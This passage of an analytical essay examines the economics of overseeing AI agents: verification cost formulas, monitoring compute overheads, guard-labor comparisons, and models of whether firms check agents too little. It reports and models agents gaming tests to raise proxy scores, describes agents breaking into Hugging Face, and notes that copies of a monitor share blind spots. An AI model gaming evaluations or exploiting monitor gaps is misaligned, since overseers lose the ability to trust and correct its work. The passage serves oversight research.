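cost = *A* + *V* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *H*

Here *A* is the cost of running the AI, *V* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *d* is the chance that the checker catches an error, and *H* is the cost of a person doing the task. The last term is there because a person who catches an error has to redo the work.

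Suppose a task takes an analyst one hour, which costs $60, and she gets it right 98% of the time. An agent does it for $1 and is right 90% of the time. She can check the result in ten minutes, for $10, and she catches 80% of the errors. The expected cost is

1 + 10 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = $15.80

Delegation pays very well here. The result is right 97.8% of the time, almost as often as if she had done everything herself.

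Now suppose the agent is right only half the time and its work takes 40 minutes to check. The expected cost is

1 + 40 + 0.50 × 0.80 × 60 = $65

The firm would do better to give the task to the analyst, who would charge it $60 and make fewer errors. Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters:

| Agent is right | Time to check | Expected cost | Final result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
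| 90% | 10 minutes | $15.80 | 97.8% |
| 50% | 10 minutes | $35.00 | 89.2% |
| 90% | 40 minutes | $45.80 | 97.8% |
| 50% | 40 minutes | $65.00 | 89.2% |

Slow checking adds $30 to the bill and unreliability adds $19.20, so an agent that is usually right can still save little money if its work is hard to verify.

The formula leaves out the damage from uncaught errors, so it understates the cost of careless checking. To account for this damage, Lijo calculates a break-even cost per error. In the best case in the table, accepting the agent's work unchecked would save $14.80 per task but let through about 7.8 more errors per hundred tasks, so checking is worth it if an error costs the firm more than about $189.

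The person who decides how carefully to check AI work may not be the one who bears the cost of errors. If an error costs the firm $500 but the analyst only the equivalent of $50, the firm wants her to check, but she has little reason to. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers switch abruptly between doing the work themselves, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks, rather than gradually checking less as the AI improves. A better AI can therefore make results worse if it leads someone who is bad at checking to stop doing the work by hand.

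Huang and colleagues also applied the formula to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician averaged 172.5 seconds per reading without AI and 116.8 with it (the paper gives no unit, but seconds seems the only plausible one). They calculated that checking took 106.7 of the 116.8 seconds. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, and the AI alone did so in 14.

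Using the AI saved about 35 minutes over the 38 cases but came with two more wrong readings, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI did cause them, using it was worthwhile only if a wrong reading is less bad than losing 18 minutes of the clinician's time, which is hard to believe in medicine. The 106.7 seconds count as checking only under the model's assumption that the clinician delegated every case. A clinician who looks at an X-ray with the AI's opinion beside it may be reading the X-ray rather than checking the AI.

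### Checking that moves elsewhere

Firms can save reviewers' time by letting agents take more steps without approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that this moves the checking to other stages instead of removing it, which it calls the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but someone has to decide beforehand what it may access and which actions need approval. While the agent works, the system has to keep records and be able to stop it. Afterward, someone has to check the result, repair any damage and, if a customer or colleague objects, find out what happened and correct it.

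In an account published by Glean, a consultant named Benjamin used an AI agent called Leo to schedule his meetings. He first had to block out lunch and travel time so that Leo would not book over them. He also had to reintroduce Leo in each new email thread because his contacts found the agent confusing. When Leo sent three duplicate invitations to an important client, Benjamin spent the rest of the day apologizing. After a year, most users handled their important meetings themselves.

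Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of these later checks in 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring or activity records. Only six clearly described where the agent stops for a check before an important action, four described a checker independent of the agent, two described how to undo a mistake, and one explained how an affected person could challenge an action. A single person classified the documents, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The audit did not measure hours, so it cannot show that these later checks take as long as the supervision they replaced.

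Writing permissions in advance can take less time than approving each action. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each approval, a set of permissions that takes eight hours to write saves time once it has replaced more than 960 approvals. A busy agent could reach that number within days. But checking can take longer if it's left until after the agent acts. A traveler can correct the date on a plane ticket in a few seconds before the agent buys it, but afterward she may spend an hour with the airline and still lose the fare.

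The displaced work may also fall on people who never used the agent, such as a colleague whose calendar it changed. Surveys of how AI users spend their own time will miss much of this work.

### Distrust or ordinary error

Most of the checking in these studies looks for ordinary mistakes. METR's developers were often tidying code to fit their projects' style, and the participants at the technology firm were trying to find the correct price of an aquarium pass. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists how they check AI-written code. About 53% run it to see whether it works, 19% read it, and 3% use automated tests. Running a program will show that it crashes, but probably not that it also copies data to an outsider.

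People sometimes correct an agent that has made no error. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies changed their requests after seeing the first results, and one was satisfied with five of the six recipes the agent should have found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve, because what counts as a correct answer varies from person to person and changes along the way.

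Probably only a small part of the 2.2 to 4.1 hours in the Work AI Index is therefore spent checking because people suspect the agent's aims or fear that an outsider has misdirected it. Nobody has measured that part, and it is hard to separate because the same review guards against every cause of bad work. The share may be much larger in work such as banking or security, where a single malicious action could do a lot of damage.

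Firms also review code written by colleagues they trust, so comparing AI code with human code gives a partial estimate of how much review time is due to distrust. Zhong and colleagues found that AI code goes through 11.8% more rounds of review. If review time is proportional to the number of rounds, about a tenth of the time spent reviewing AI code is extra. That extra time reflects both distrust and real differences in quality. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time they take. Running the program moved up from an average rank of 6.0 for human-written code to 4.9 for AI-written code. Reviewers evidently want different evidence when the code comes from an AI, but a ranking cannot show whether they spend more time in total.

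An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could give reviewers identical code with the same stated error rate, telling half that a trusted colleague wrote it and half that an agent did. Any extra time the second group spent would come from distrust of the agent, because the chance of an ordinary mistake would be the same. Researchers could also tell some reviewers that the agent had read unfamiliar websites, to measure how much review time the possibility of outside interference adds.

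Firms could collect simpler data by recording why a reviewer made each correction. The agent may have made a mistake, ignored an instruction, or followed an instruction from a stranger, or the reviewer may have changed her mind. These records would still understate how much checking is due to distrust, because a reviewer can spend an hour looking for sabotage and find only a minor mistake.

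## The two costs on one scale

Bowles and Jayadev estimate that roughly one US employee in five does guard labor, and OpenAI puts its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The first figure is a share of all employees, including those who do guard labor, while the second leaves the monitoring out of the total. Guard labor is larger whether both are measured as a share of the total (about 20% against 16.7%) or relative to the remaining labor or computing (about 25% against 20%).

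Confusing the two ratios matters little when oversight is cheap, since a 1% overhead is also about a 1% share of the combined cost. The error grows as oversight gets more expensive. If a firm spends as much on oversight as on the work itself, the overhead is 100% and the share is 50%.

### Every figure on both scales

The table also includes Petach and Wilson's newer estimate of guard labor and the 6.4 hours a week from the survey by Hinds and colleagues, with the hours expressed as a share of a 40-hour week.

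| Figure | Share | Overhead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guard labor, 2002 | 26.1% | 35.3% | Makers of locks and monitoring devices, unpaid guarding |
| Employed guard labor, 2002 | about 20% | about 25% | The same, plus prisoners and the unemployed |
| Guard labor by occupation, 2017 | 29.4% | 41.6% | Prisoners and the unemployed |
| Supervisors and the people who produce, 2002 | 17.5% | 21.2% | Police, private guards, the military, prisoners and the unemployed |
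| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | 16.7% | 20% | Staff time, security engineering, investigations, pauses, unmonitored computing |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers | about 1% | about 1% | Monitoring of the agent's own conduct, staff time |
| All time spent making AI usable | 16% | 19% | Machine monitoring, audits, investigations |
| The part of that time spent checking | 5.5% to 10.3% | 5.8% to 11.4% | The same |

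The fourth row is the closest match to a computing bill. Supervisors made up 15.7% of the labor force in 2002, but the labor force also included soldiers, police and unemployed people, who have no counterpart in OpenAI's figure. Without them, there are 15.7 supervisors for every 73.9 people who produce something, so supervisors make up 17.5% of the remaining group (15.7 / 89.6).

The 40-hour week is an assumption. Hinds and colleagues surveyed people who work at least 30 hours and describe 11 hours as just under a third of the week, which suggests a week of about 35 hours. In that case, 6.4 hours would be 18% of the week.

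The choice of base also matters more for these hours than for any other figure in the table. The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time people spend on AI, an overhead of 59% on the rest of that time. This base is better for a comparison with OpenAI's 20%, which also covers only the work being monitored. Guard labor is a share of the whole labor force, so the comparable figure is checking as a share of all workers' hours, including those of people who never use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau found in March 2026 that about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job. If all of them checked AI work for 2.2 to 4.1 hours a week, checking would take 3% to 6% of the country's working time. The true figure is probably lower, because the people Hinds and colleagues surveyed use AI more than most.

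### A fifth of what?

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's 20% as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". This takes an overhead for a share, since even a cluster that ran nothing except monitored work would devote only a sixth of its capacity to monitoring.

It also assumes that OpenAI monitors everything on the cluster. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If the monitored work and its monitors together took up 60% of a cluster, the monitors would use 10% of it, and at 30% they would use 5%. This error could therefore be much larger than the first.

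### Similar numbers, different burdens

The 17.5% for supervisors and the 16.7% for OpenAI are close only by coincidence, since the first is based on a count of people across a national economy and the second on computing at a single company.

Measuring human supervision by pay instead of headcount widens the gap between the two figures. US managers earn about twice the average wage. If supervisors earn twice as much as the people they supervise, they receive 30% of the combined payroll. OpenAI's figure needs no adjustment because it already measures the resources monitoring uses.

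Guard labor also includes police and armies, which protect households as well as firms. A company that replaced its whole staff with agents would still pay taxes for both. The AI figures leave out the security staff who answer alarms, the regulators, and the managers of the people who run the agents. Adding the two costs would not fix these differences in coverage, because the costs overlap. A manager who spends the morning checking an agent's report already counts as a supervisor under guard labor, so the sum would include her morning twice.

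What a measure counts can change a ranking. In a graph reproduced by The Society Pages, Bowles and Jayadev count only protective service workers, and the United States comes first among 16 countries. That count excludes work supervisors, prisoners and the doormen of expensive apartment buildings. On their international measure, which includes supervisors and the unemployed, Greece comes first. Two AI developers could likewise switch places in a ranking of monitoring costs if one published only its computing costs and the other also included staff costs.

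A large share does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. Hinds and colleagues found that people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time making it usable, compared with 33% for those who gained least. Careful checking may produce better results, or people who get good results may give AI harder work, which needs more checking.

### A hundred workers and a fleet of agents

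The share and the burden can diverge. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, of whom 84 process insurance claims and 16 supervise them. Each employee costs $400 a day, and each claims worker handles ten claims a day.

The firm then switches to agents that process the same 840 claims equally well. Each claim takes one run, which costs $5 in computing. Machine monitoring adds 20% to that cost, as at OpenAI. People also review 5% of the runs, spending half an hour on each at $50 an hour. That comes to 21 hours of review a day, which takes fewer than three reviewers.

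| Daily cost | Human staff | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Processing claims | $33,600 | $4,200 |
| Machine monitoring | none | $840 |
| Supervisors or reviewers | $6,400 | $1,050 |
| Total | $40,000 | $6,090 |
| Oversight as a share of the total | 16% | 31% |
| Oversight per claim | $7.62 | $2.25 |

The firm spends 70% less on oversight, but oversight's share of the bill nearly doubles because the cost of processing a claim has fallen even more, to an eighth of what it was.

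Whether people or machines account for most of the oversight cost depends on the price of computing and how many runs the firm sends to reviewers. The next table shows human review as a share of the total cost.

| Computing per run | 1% of runs reviewed | 5% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| $5 | 4% | 17% | 45% |
| $1 | 17% | 51% | 81% |

At $5 a run, human review makes up half of the total cost when the firm reviews 24% of runs, and at $1 a run, when it reviews 4.8%. Above these rates, human review costs more than the run and its machine monitoring together.

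As computing gets cheaper, a firm has less to gain from a cheaper monitor and more from one that raises fewer false alarms. At $1 a run with 5% reviewed, the total is $2,058 a day. Free monitoring would save $168 of that, while halving the number of reviews would save $525.

AI agents can cost less than human staff even when oversight makes up most of the bill. If the firm had a person review every $5 run, it would need more than 50 reviewers, and oversight would account for 84% of the total. That total would be $26,040 a day, 35% less than the human staff cost. The saving depends on review being faster than the work itself. In the example, a claims worker takes 48 minutes per claim and a reviewer takes 30. If review took 50 minutes, the firm would save nothing by switching to agents.

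The example so far leaves out the same costs as the published AI figures. Leaving out a salary distorts the agents' overhead more than the staff's because the agents' work is cheaper. Adding one manager for the reviewers and one security analyst, at $400 a day each, raises the agents' overhead from 45% to 64%. Two more supervisors would raise the human staff's overhead only from 19% to 21%.

### How the costs grow

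A supervisor can watch only a limited number of people, and she needs pay and supervision herself. If everyone in charge watches six people, 216 workers need 36 supervisors, who need six managers, who need a director. That makes 43 supervisory staff for 216 workers, an overhead of 19.9%. For 1,296 workers the overhead is 20.0%. When each person in charge watches *n* others, the overhead approaches 1 / (*n* − 1) as the firm grows.

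Supervising the supervisors therefore adds relatively little cost. The first layer of supervisors accounts for 16.7 of the 20 points, and all the layers above it account for the other 3.3, or somewhat more if senior managers earn more. But the cost of supervision per worker does not fall as the firm grows. Bowles and Jayadev make the same assumption in their labor discipline model, in which the employer buys a certain amount of monitoring for each hour of labor she hires.

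A firm can copy a good monitoring model without the recruiting and training that another human guard would require, but each copy still uses computing power. OpenAI's detectors run at every token, so ten times as many agents need about ten times as much monitoring. The running cost per agent stays roughly flat, as it does with human supervisors, and only the cost of building and testing the monitor falls as the firm spreads it over more runs.

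Using human reviewers brings back the layers of supervision. If the claims firm grew a hundredfold and still sent 5% of runs to people, it would need about 260 reviewers and, at six people per supervisor, about 50 managers. It can avoid this only by reviewing a smaller fraction of runs or by giving more of the reviewing to machines. OpenAI is planning a similar shift to machines in security, where it expects models to do most of the work soon. It says this will let its safeguards scale with its models' capabilities.

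One disadvantage of copying a monitor is that the copies tend to make the same mistakes when given the same evidence. Suppose each human supervisor has a 10% chance of overlooking a new kind of false claim. If 16 supervisors judge independently, one or two will probably overlook it and the rest will notice, so about a tenth of these claims get through and the firm soon learns about them. If the firm instead uses 16 copies of a monitor with the same 10% chance of overlooking this kind of claim, there is a 90% chance that every copy catches it and a 10% chance that none does.

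The average loss is the same for human supervisors and copies of an AI monitor. But in the bad case, the copies let everything through and nobody raises an alarm, so the losses can continue for a long time. The difference is smaller in real firms, because supervisors with the same training also overlook the same things. Copies also have one advantage, since an engineer who finds the gap can close it in all of them at once.

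A firm can reduce the risk by adding a monitor from a different developer. If the second monitor costs as much as the first, overhead rises from 20% to 40%, and monitoring's share of the total cost rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. The second monitor is worth the money only to the extent that it detects problems the first one misses. A firm with 16 human supervisors already has some variety of judgment at no extra cost.

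### What a firm would have to publish

The conversions are arithmetic, so they hold whatever the figures measure. OpenAI's 20% can also be compared with the 23% that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers added, because both are overheads on computing, although the two systems look for different things. It is fairly safe to say that Americans spend more time supervising one another than checking AI. Supervisors were 15.7% of the labor force in 2002. If they spent half their time on production, that would leave about 8% for supervision, compared with a generous estimate of 3% to 6% for checking AI.

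Comparing the cost of supervising workers with the cost of monitoring agents is only suggestive. The figures for supervisors and OpenAI's monitoring match closely, but that doesn't show what either would cost if it did the other's job.

A sound comparison would require a firm to choose one kind of work that both people and agents do and publish the cost of each accepted result. For agents, the firm would report the computing used for the work and for monitoring, the fraction of runs that people review, and the hours and pay of the reviewers, their managers and the security staff. It should list audits, investigations and pauses separately, because they are irregular and one bad month could distort the other figures. For people, it would report supervisors' pay and estimate how much of their time goes into training and coordination.

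The firm would also have to report the losses from bad work that got through. Otherwise, it could make either side look cheap by checking less.

Much of this data is already in payroll records and computing bills, but the hours spent on checking are harder to collect. A firm partway through a switch to agents is best placed to collect them, because it can divide similar claims at random between its staff and its agents in the same month and have the same people review both. A useful first step for OpenAI would be to publish how much of its total computing it monitors.

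## Whether competing firms check too little

A firm can lower its oversight costs by checking less, and some of the resulting harm may fall on people who have no dealings with it. In that case, the level of checking that is most profitable for the firm is lower than the level that would be best for everyone. Economists have begun to model how common this is, and in one of their models firms sometimes check too much.

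### An agent that harms other companies

Suppose a trucking company uses an agent to book unloading slots on a port's website, which many other companies also use. The agent makes 100,000 bookings a year, and 1,000 of them go wrong in a way that jams the site. Each failure costs the trucking company $20 and costs the other companies $180 in waiting time.

| Checking | Its cost | Failures that remain | Cost to the company, with checking | Cost to everyone, with checking |
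|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Light | $5,000 | 500 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
| Moderate | $20,000 | 200 | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Thorough | $60,000 | 100 | $62,000 | $80,000 |

The company does best with light checking, but moderate checking gives the lowest total cost. Thorough checking would raise the total, because it costs another $40,000 and prevents only $20,000 more harm.

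Economists call the $180 an externality, a cost that the party who causes it does not pay. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face bore part of the cost even though it had not chosen to use them.

Competition by itself does not make firms careless. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build products on one developer's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose reputation or pay fines when their chatbots make errors. An agency that makes its chatbot safer reduces these losses and wins sales from rivals, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy's model covers minor errors, not catastrophes,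 and safety investment in it means extra training rather than checking. Still, it suggests that firms neglect safety mainly when the harm falls outside the market, as at the port.

### A race between two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will leave more and more of their agents' work unchecked. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

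cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn from the outcome whether the work was right. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to become apparent. The formula includes the whole wait, because the person who approved the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. An experienced reviewer can often predict the outcome before then.

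An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. A firm can have a person check the task when checking costs no more than the firm is willing to spend. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The task counts below are invented to show what happens when computing gets cheaper and nothing else changes.

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Is checking affordable? | Tasks at first | Tasks later |
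|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 | 40 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 25 | 40 |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 15 | 10 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 25 | 10 |

At first, agents can do 60 of the 100 tasks and people can affordably check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10, the measurability gap. Later, agents can do 80 tasks while people can still check only 50, so the gap grows to 30. The gap understates the danger because it takes the number of tasks that agents do unchecked and subtracts the number that people can check but agents can't do. The number of unchecked tasks rises from 25 to 40.

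Checking may also get more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing it, and agents are taking over the routine jobs that juniors used to learn from. In the model, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to how much people practice, so halving practice eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of checking. Experienced reviewers also help automate their own jobs, since developers can train models on their corrections.

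### Why a firm might leave work unchecked

Agents will do the tasks in the Runaway Risk zone if firms profit from letting them. Catalini and colleagues suppose that a firm chooses its verification budget to minimize

cost of checking + *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Here *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share of it that the firm can verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents follow their principal's intentions, from 0 to 1. The product of the last three factors is the amount of work that is both unverified and misaligned. Each unit of that work costs the firm *ℓ* in lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation.

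If *ℓ* is zero, checking only adds to the firm's costs, so the firm does as little as it can. This is why Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment privately rational. The trucking company pays for a tenth of the harm its agent does, so it does some checking, but not enough.

They add two reasons why competition makes this worse. A firm that works out how to check agents creates tools and precedents that its rivals can use, so it receives only part of the benefit. Also, if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they will pay the same for both, so a seller who checks will lose money.

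These arguments are reasonable but theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate the cost to automate or the cost to verify. Some of their conclusions follow almost directly from how they define these costs. In their main model, computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the formula for the cost to verify. More computing power therefore widens the gap unless something else lowers the cost to verify, such as more experienced reviewers or tools that reveal errors sooner. Catalini and colleagues also leave the full mathematics of several extensions, including the one on firms' incentives, to a later version.

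In the main model, more experience makes checking cheaper, but in an extension, reviewers' wages rise faster than their experience. If the wage grows with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much. Losing experienced reviewers would then make checking cheaper, which contradicts the main argument. A shortage of experts could still raise their pay, but the formula does not include this effect.

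In *Import AI 447*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark enjoys the paper's ideas but wonders whether its economic theory is "theory slop", meaning AI-written material included for show. He says he can't know. Catalini and colleagues do thank four AI systems for help with the manuscript, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

### Can AI do most of the checking?

The argument depends on the premise that people must do the verifying, which is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into an automated test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it from verification to ordinary work that an agent can do. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet check, and the premise matters only if much of the checking still falls in that category.

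AI's work is easier to check in some fields than in others. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to predict protein shapes or find mathematical proofs, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Software is harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still contain a hidden security flaw. For business strategy, nobody can be sure for years whether the work was good, even with a faster monitor.

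AI already does much of the checking in OpenAI's monitoring and in code review. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting firms use a person or an AI checker, whichever is cheaper. But they argue that an AI checker is likely to miss the same errors as the agent, because the two learned from similar data. They represent this with a penalty "much greater than one" but do not measure it.

Shared blind spots alone do not show that people are better checkers than AI. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. Suppose an AI checker cannot detect a fifth of the agent's errors and catches 90% of the rest. It would catch 72% overall, and its blind spots would have to cover 40% of errors before it did as badly as the people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a small study of ordinary web tasks.

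The stronger case for human reviewers is that a blind spot persists until somebody finds it. A person who reviews a sample of the work that the AI checker approved can discover a kind of error that the checker always misses. Human time then limits how quickly a firm finds new blind spots, not how much work its agents can do. The premise that blind spots persist until somebody finds them looks sound for work whose results take years to appear, but weak for most routine work.

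### An agent that divides its effort

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices can restrain misaligned agents. Human reviewers are not scarce in his model.

Each firm installs some AI capacity and gives an agent control of it. The agent uses part of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to raising a proxy score, for instance by passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was meant to test. The owner knows this happens but cannot prevent it. After the agent has divided the capacity, the owner hires people to work with the useful AI output. A shared loss may then destroy part of every firm's output, and it becomes more likely as the total capacity diverted by all the agents grows.

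The agent's objective includes both the firm's expected profit and the proxy score. If it diverts anything, it does so up to the point where

*m* × *R* = *ψ* / (*b₀* + *b*)

On the left, *R* is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a common loss. The right side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the score, which depends on the weight *ψ* that the objective gives to the score, the amount *b* already diverted, and a constant *b₀* that sets how fast the gains shrink. If the left side is at least as large as the right when *b* is zero, the agent diverts nothing, even with a misaligned objective.

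If all agents divert more, they leave less useful AI work for people to build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which raises *R* and gives each agent a reason to divert less. The wages of human staff therefore restrain the agents, whereas in the labor discipline model a wage restrains the worker who receives it.

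The common loss has the opposite effect. More diversion makes the loss more likely, so *m* falls. The proxy score does not fall with it, because an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's revenue. Useful work then counts for less in the agent's objective, so the agent diverts even more.

The two forces can balance at more than one level of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, where the common loss would destroy 99% of output, they balance at three different levels. The other columns follow from his formulas.

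| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Fraction of profit the firm expects to keep (*m*) | Profit from another unit of useful work (*R*) | *m* × *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.02 |

An additional unit of useful work is five times as profitable in the bottom row as in the top row, because useful work is scarcer and labor is cheaper. But the firm can expect to keep almost none of that profit, so the unit adds only about an eighth as much to the agent's objective as it does in the top row. The same economy could end up in the top or bottom row, depending on how much diversion agents expect from one another. The middle row is unstable, so a small change in expectations would move the economy away from it.

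When diversion is low, falling wages do little to restrain the agents' response to a higher risk of loss. Pinter's formulas imply that they reduce that response by less than 2% in the top row and by about 14% in the bottom row. Most of the restraint comes from diminishing returns, since each further unit diverted adds less to the score and takes away work that is more valuable.

The wage effect also requires an agent that responds to the firm's profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might do so if the firm's revenue paid for the agent's computing. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the models they tested didn't do better work when success would bring about an outcome the models ranked highly.

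### When firms buy too much verification

In an extension, Pinter lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. Each step of verification lowers *ψ*, the weight on the proxy score, by the same percentage, and costs more than the step before. Each owner chooses how much AI capacity and verification to buy.

If there is no common loss, owners buy too much verification. An owner who verifies more gets more useful work from the agent and expects to hire the people this requires at the current wage. But when all owners do the same, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work is then less profitable than each owner expected, and the agents again divert some capacity. People would be better off if all owners cut verification slightly.

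Shapiro and Stiglitz also found that competing employers can monitor too much, though for a different reason. In both models, the waste comes from effects on the labor market that no single firm takes into account.

With a common loss, verification also makes the loss less likely, and the lower risk gives agents more reason to do useful work. Pinter shows that these two benefits may or may not outweigh the wage effect. The next table applies his formulas to his numerical example, in which the common loss has about a 4% chance of happening and would destroy half of output. It shows what happens, per $100,000 of people's current consumption, if all firms verify enough to lower *ψ* by another tenth.

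| Effect of more verification | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Higher wages, which make useful AI work less profitable | −$56 |
| More useful work because the risk is lower | +$15 |
| Smaller expected losses | +$221 |
| Total | about +$180 |

In this example, firms verify too little. If the chance of the common loss were only about 1%, the gains would roughly equal the wage effect, and if it were lower, firms would verify too much. The figures are invented, so the 1% is not an estimate of the threshold in the real economy.

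In Pinter's clearest result, all firms cut their AI capacity by 4.5% and spend the savings on verification, lowering *ψ* by the same tenth. The agents have less capacity but divert less of it, so useful work stays about the same and wages do not rise. Diversion falls by about 12%, which makes the common loss less likely. The gain is about $370 per $100,000 of consumption, twice the gain from extra verification alone.

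A small shift of this kind always helps in Pinter's model if there is a risk of common loss, the agents divert something, and the feedback from risk to diversion isn't strong enough to cause a runaway increase. Without the common loss, the shift makes no difference. The result applies only when all firms make the shift together. A subsidy for verification might lead firms to change their capacity in some other way, and Pinter does not calculate the subsidy's effect.

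### Asking AI models for the numbers

No data exist on how much capacity agents divert or how likely a common loss is, so Pinter collected estimates from AI models, with three answers each from versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The scenario was 10,000 identical British software firms over one year. He asked how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

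With the models' central answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3% a year. In all twelve cases only one outcome is possible, so the economy can't shift to one with high diversion. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These results establish very little. The low diversion figure comes mostly from the models themselves, since Pinter asked them for it directly. Twelve answers from four models trained on much of the same text are far from twelve independent measurements. The answers also used different definitions of diversion, and Pinter could not verify which model versions produced them. Some of the models' worst-case scenarios imply a common loss with a probability of 68% or 83%. Pinter also produced an economy with three possible outcomes by combining extreme values from one answer's ranges.

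The answers also do not settle whether firms verify too little. Putting the twelve sets of central answers into Pinter's formulas gives a small benefit from extra verification in eleven cases and a tiny loss in the other. In the exception, the assumed chance of a common loss at 10% diversion is 0.5%, compared with 1% or 2% in most of the others. The conclusion can therefore depend on a difference of half a percentage point between guesses. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory and suggests measuring how much agents divert and how they respond to prices and reward rules.

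### What evidence would decide

Both papers imply that firms will spend too much on agents relative to checking them when the agents can harm outsiders. When a firm bears all the harm itself, it does the right amount of checking in Catalini and colleagues' model but too much in Pinter's. Catalini and colleagues expect one firm's checking to help other firms by producing tools and knowledge, while Pinter expects it to raise the wages other firms pay.

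Researchers could test Pinter's wage effect by giving an agent the same programming job many times, varying how profitable working software would be for the firm, and counting how often the agent games the tests. If profit makes no difference, wages cannot restrain diversion, and Pinter's reason for expecting too much verification no longer holds.

For Catalini and colleagues, the important measurement is how much human review an agent needs as its work gets longer and harder. A firm could record the hours of human review per thousand tasks and have experts check a random sample of finished work to see whether quality had fallen. If the hours kept falling while quality held up, human time would not be the limit that Catalini and colleagues describe. The same sample would also show how often the AI checker and the agent make the same mistakes.

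Researchers can more easily study whether firms ignore harm to outsiders. Incident reports could list the harm a failure did to the firm separately from the harm it did to others. If one country or state made firms pay for more of the harm they cause others, researchers could see whether firms there began to check more than similar firms elsewhere.

OpenAI's response to the July break-in already provides some evidence on whether firms check too little. There is no sign that a court or regulator ordered the new monitoring, so harming others evidently has some consequences for the company, if only for its reputation and the security of its own systems. But OpenAI built the monitoring system only after the break-in, which suggests that its earlier monitoring was too light by the standards it later adopted. This is one company's response to one incident, so it can't show how most firms behave.

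### Liability and insurance

The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause, though paying for part of it may be enough. If the trucking company had to pay for a little more than a sixth of the harm to others, moderate checking would become its cheapest choice. It would move to thorough checking, which is wasteful, only if damages came to more than about twice the harm.

Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them. If the other companies could trace one jam in ten to the agent, the trucking company would pay for a tenth of the harm and keep checking lightly. Tracing one in five would be enough to change its choice. Records of what agents do therefore make liability more effective.

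It matters less whether the law makes the developer or the firms using the model pay, since Tsoy finds similar results in both cases. In his analysis, minimum safety standards also raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Insurance can help firms that could not afford a large claim, provided that the premium depends on how well they check. The trucking company's agent does $90,000 of harm to others each year with light checking and $36,000 with moderate checking. An insurer that charged those amounts would give the company a reason to spend another $15,000 on checking to save $54,000 in premiums, whereas a flat premium would not. Catalini and colleagues argue that insurers need standard incident reports and auditable records to price such risks. They expect some software companies to sell guaranteed results, and the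 guarantee to become more valuable than the software. Only a few firms may have enough money and expertise to offer such a guarantee.

A common loss of the kind Pinter describes is much harder to insure. An insurer can cover ordinary accidents because only a few customers claim in any year, but after a common loss every customer would claim at once. Victims would also struggle to show whose agent had caused the loss.

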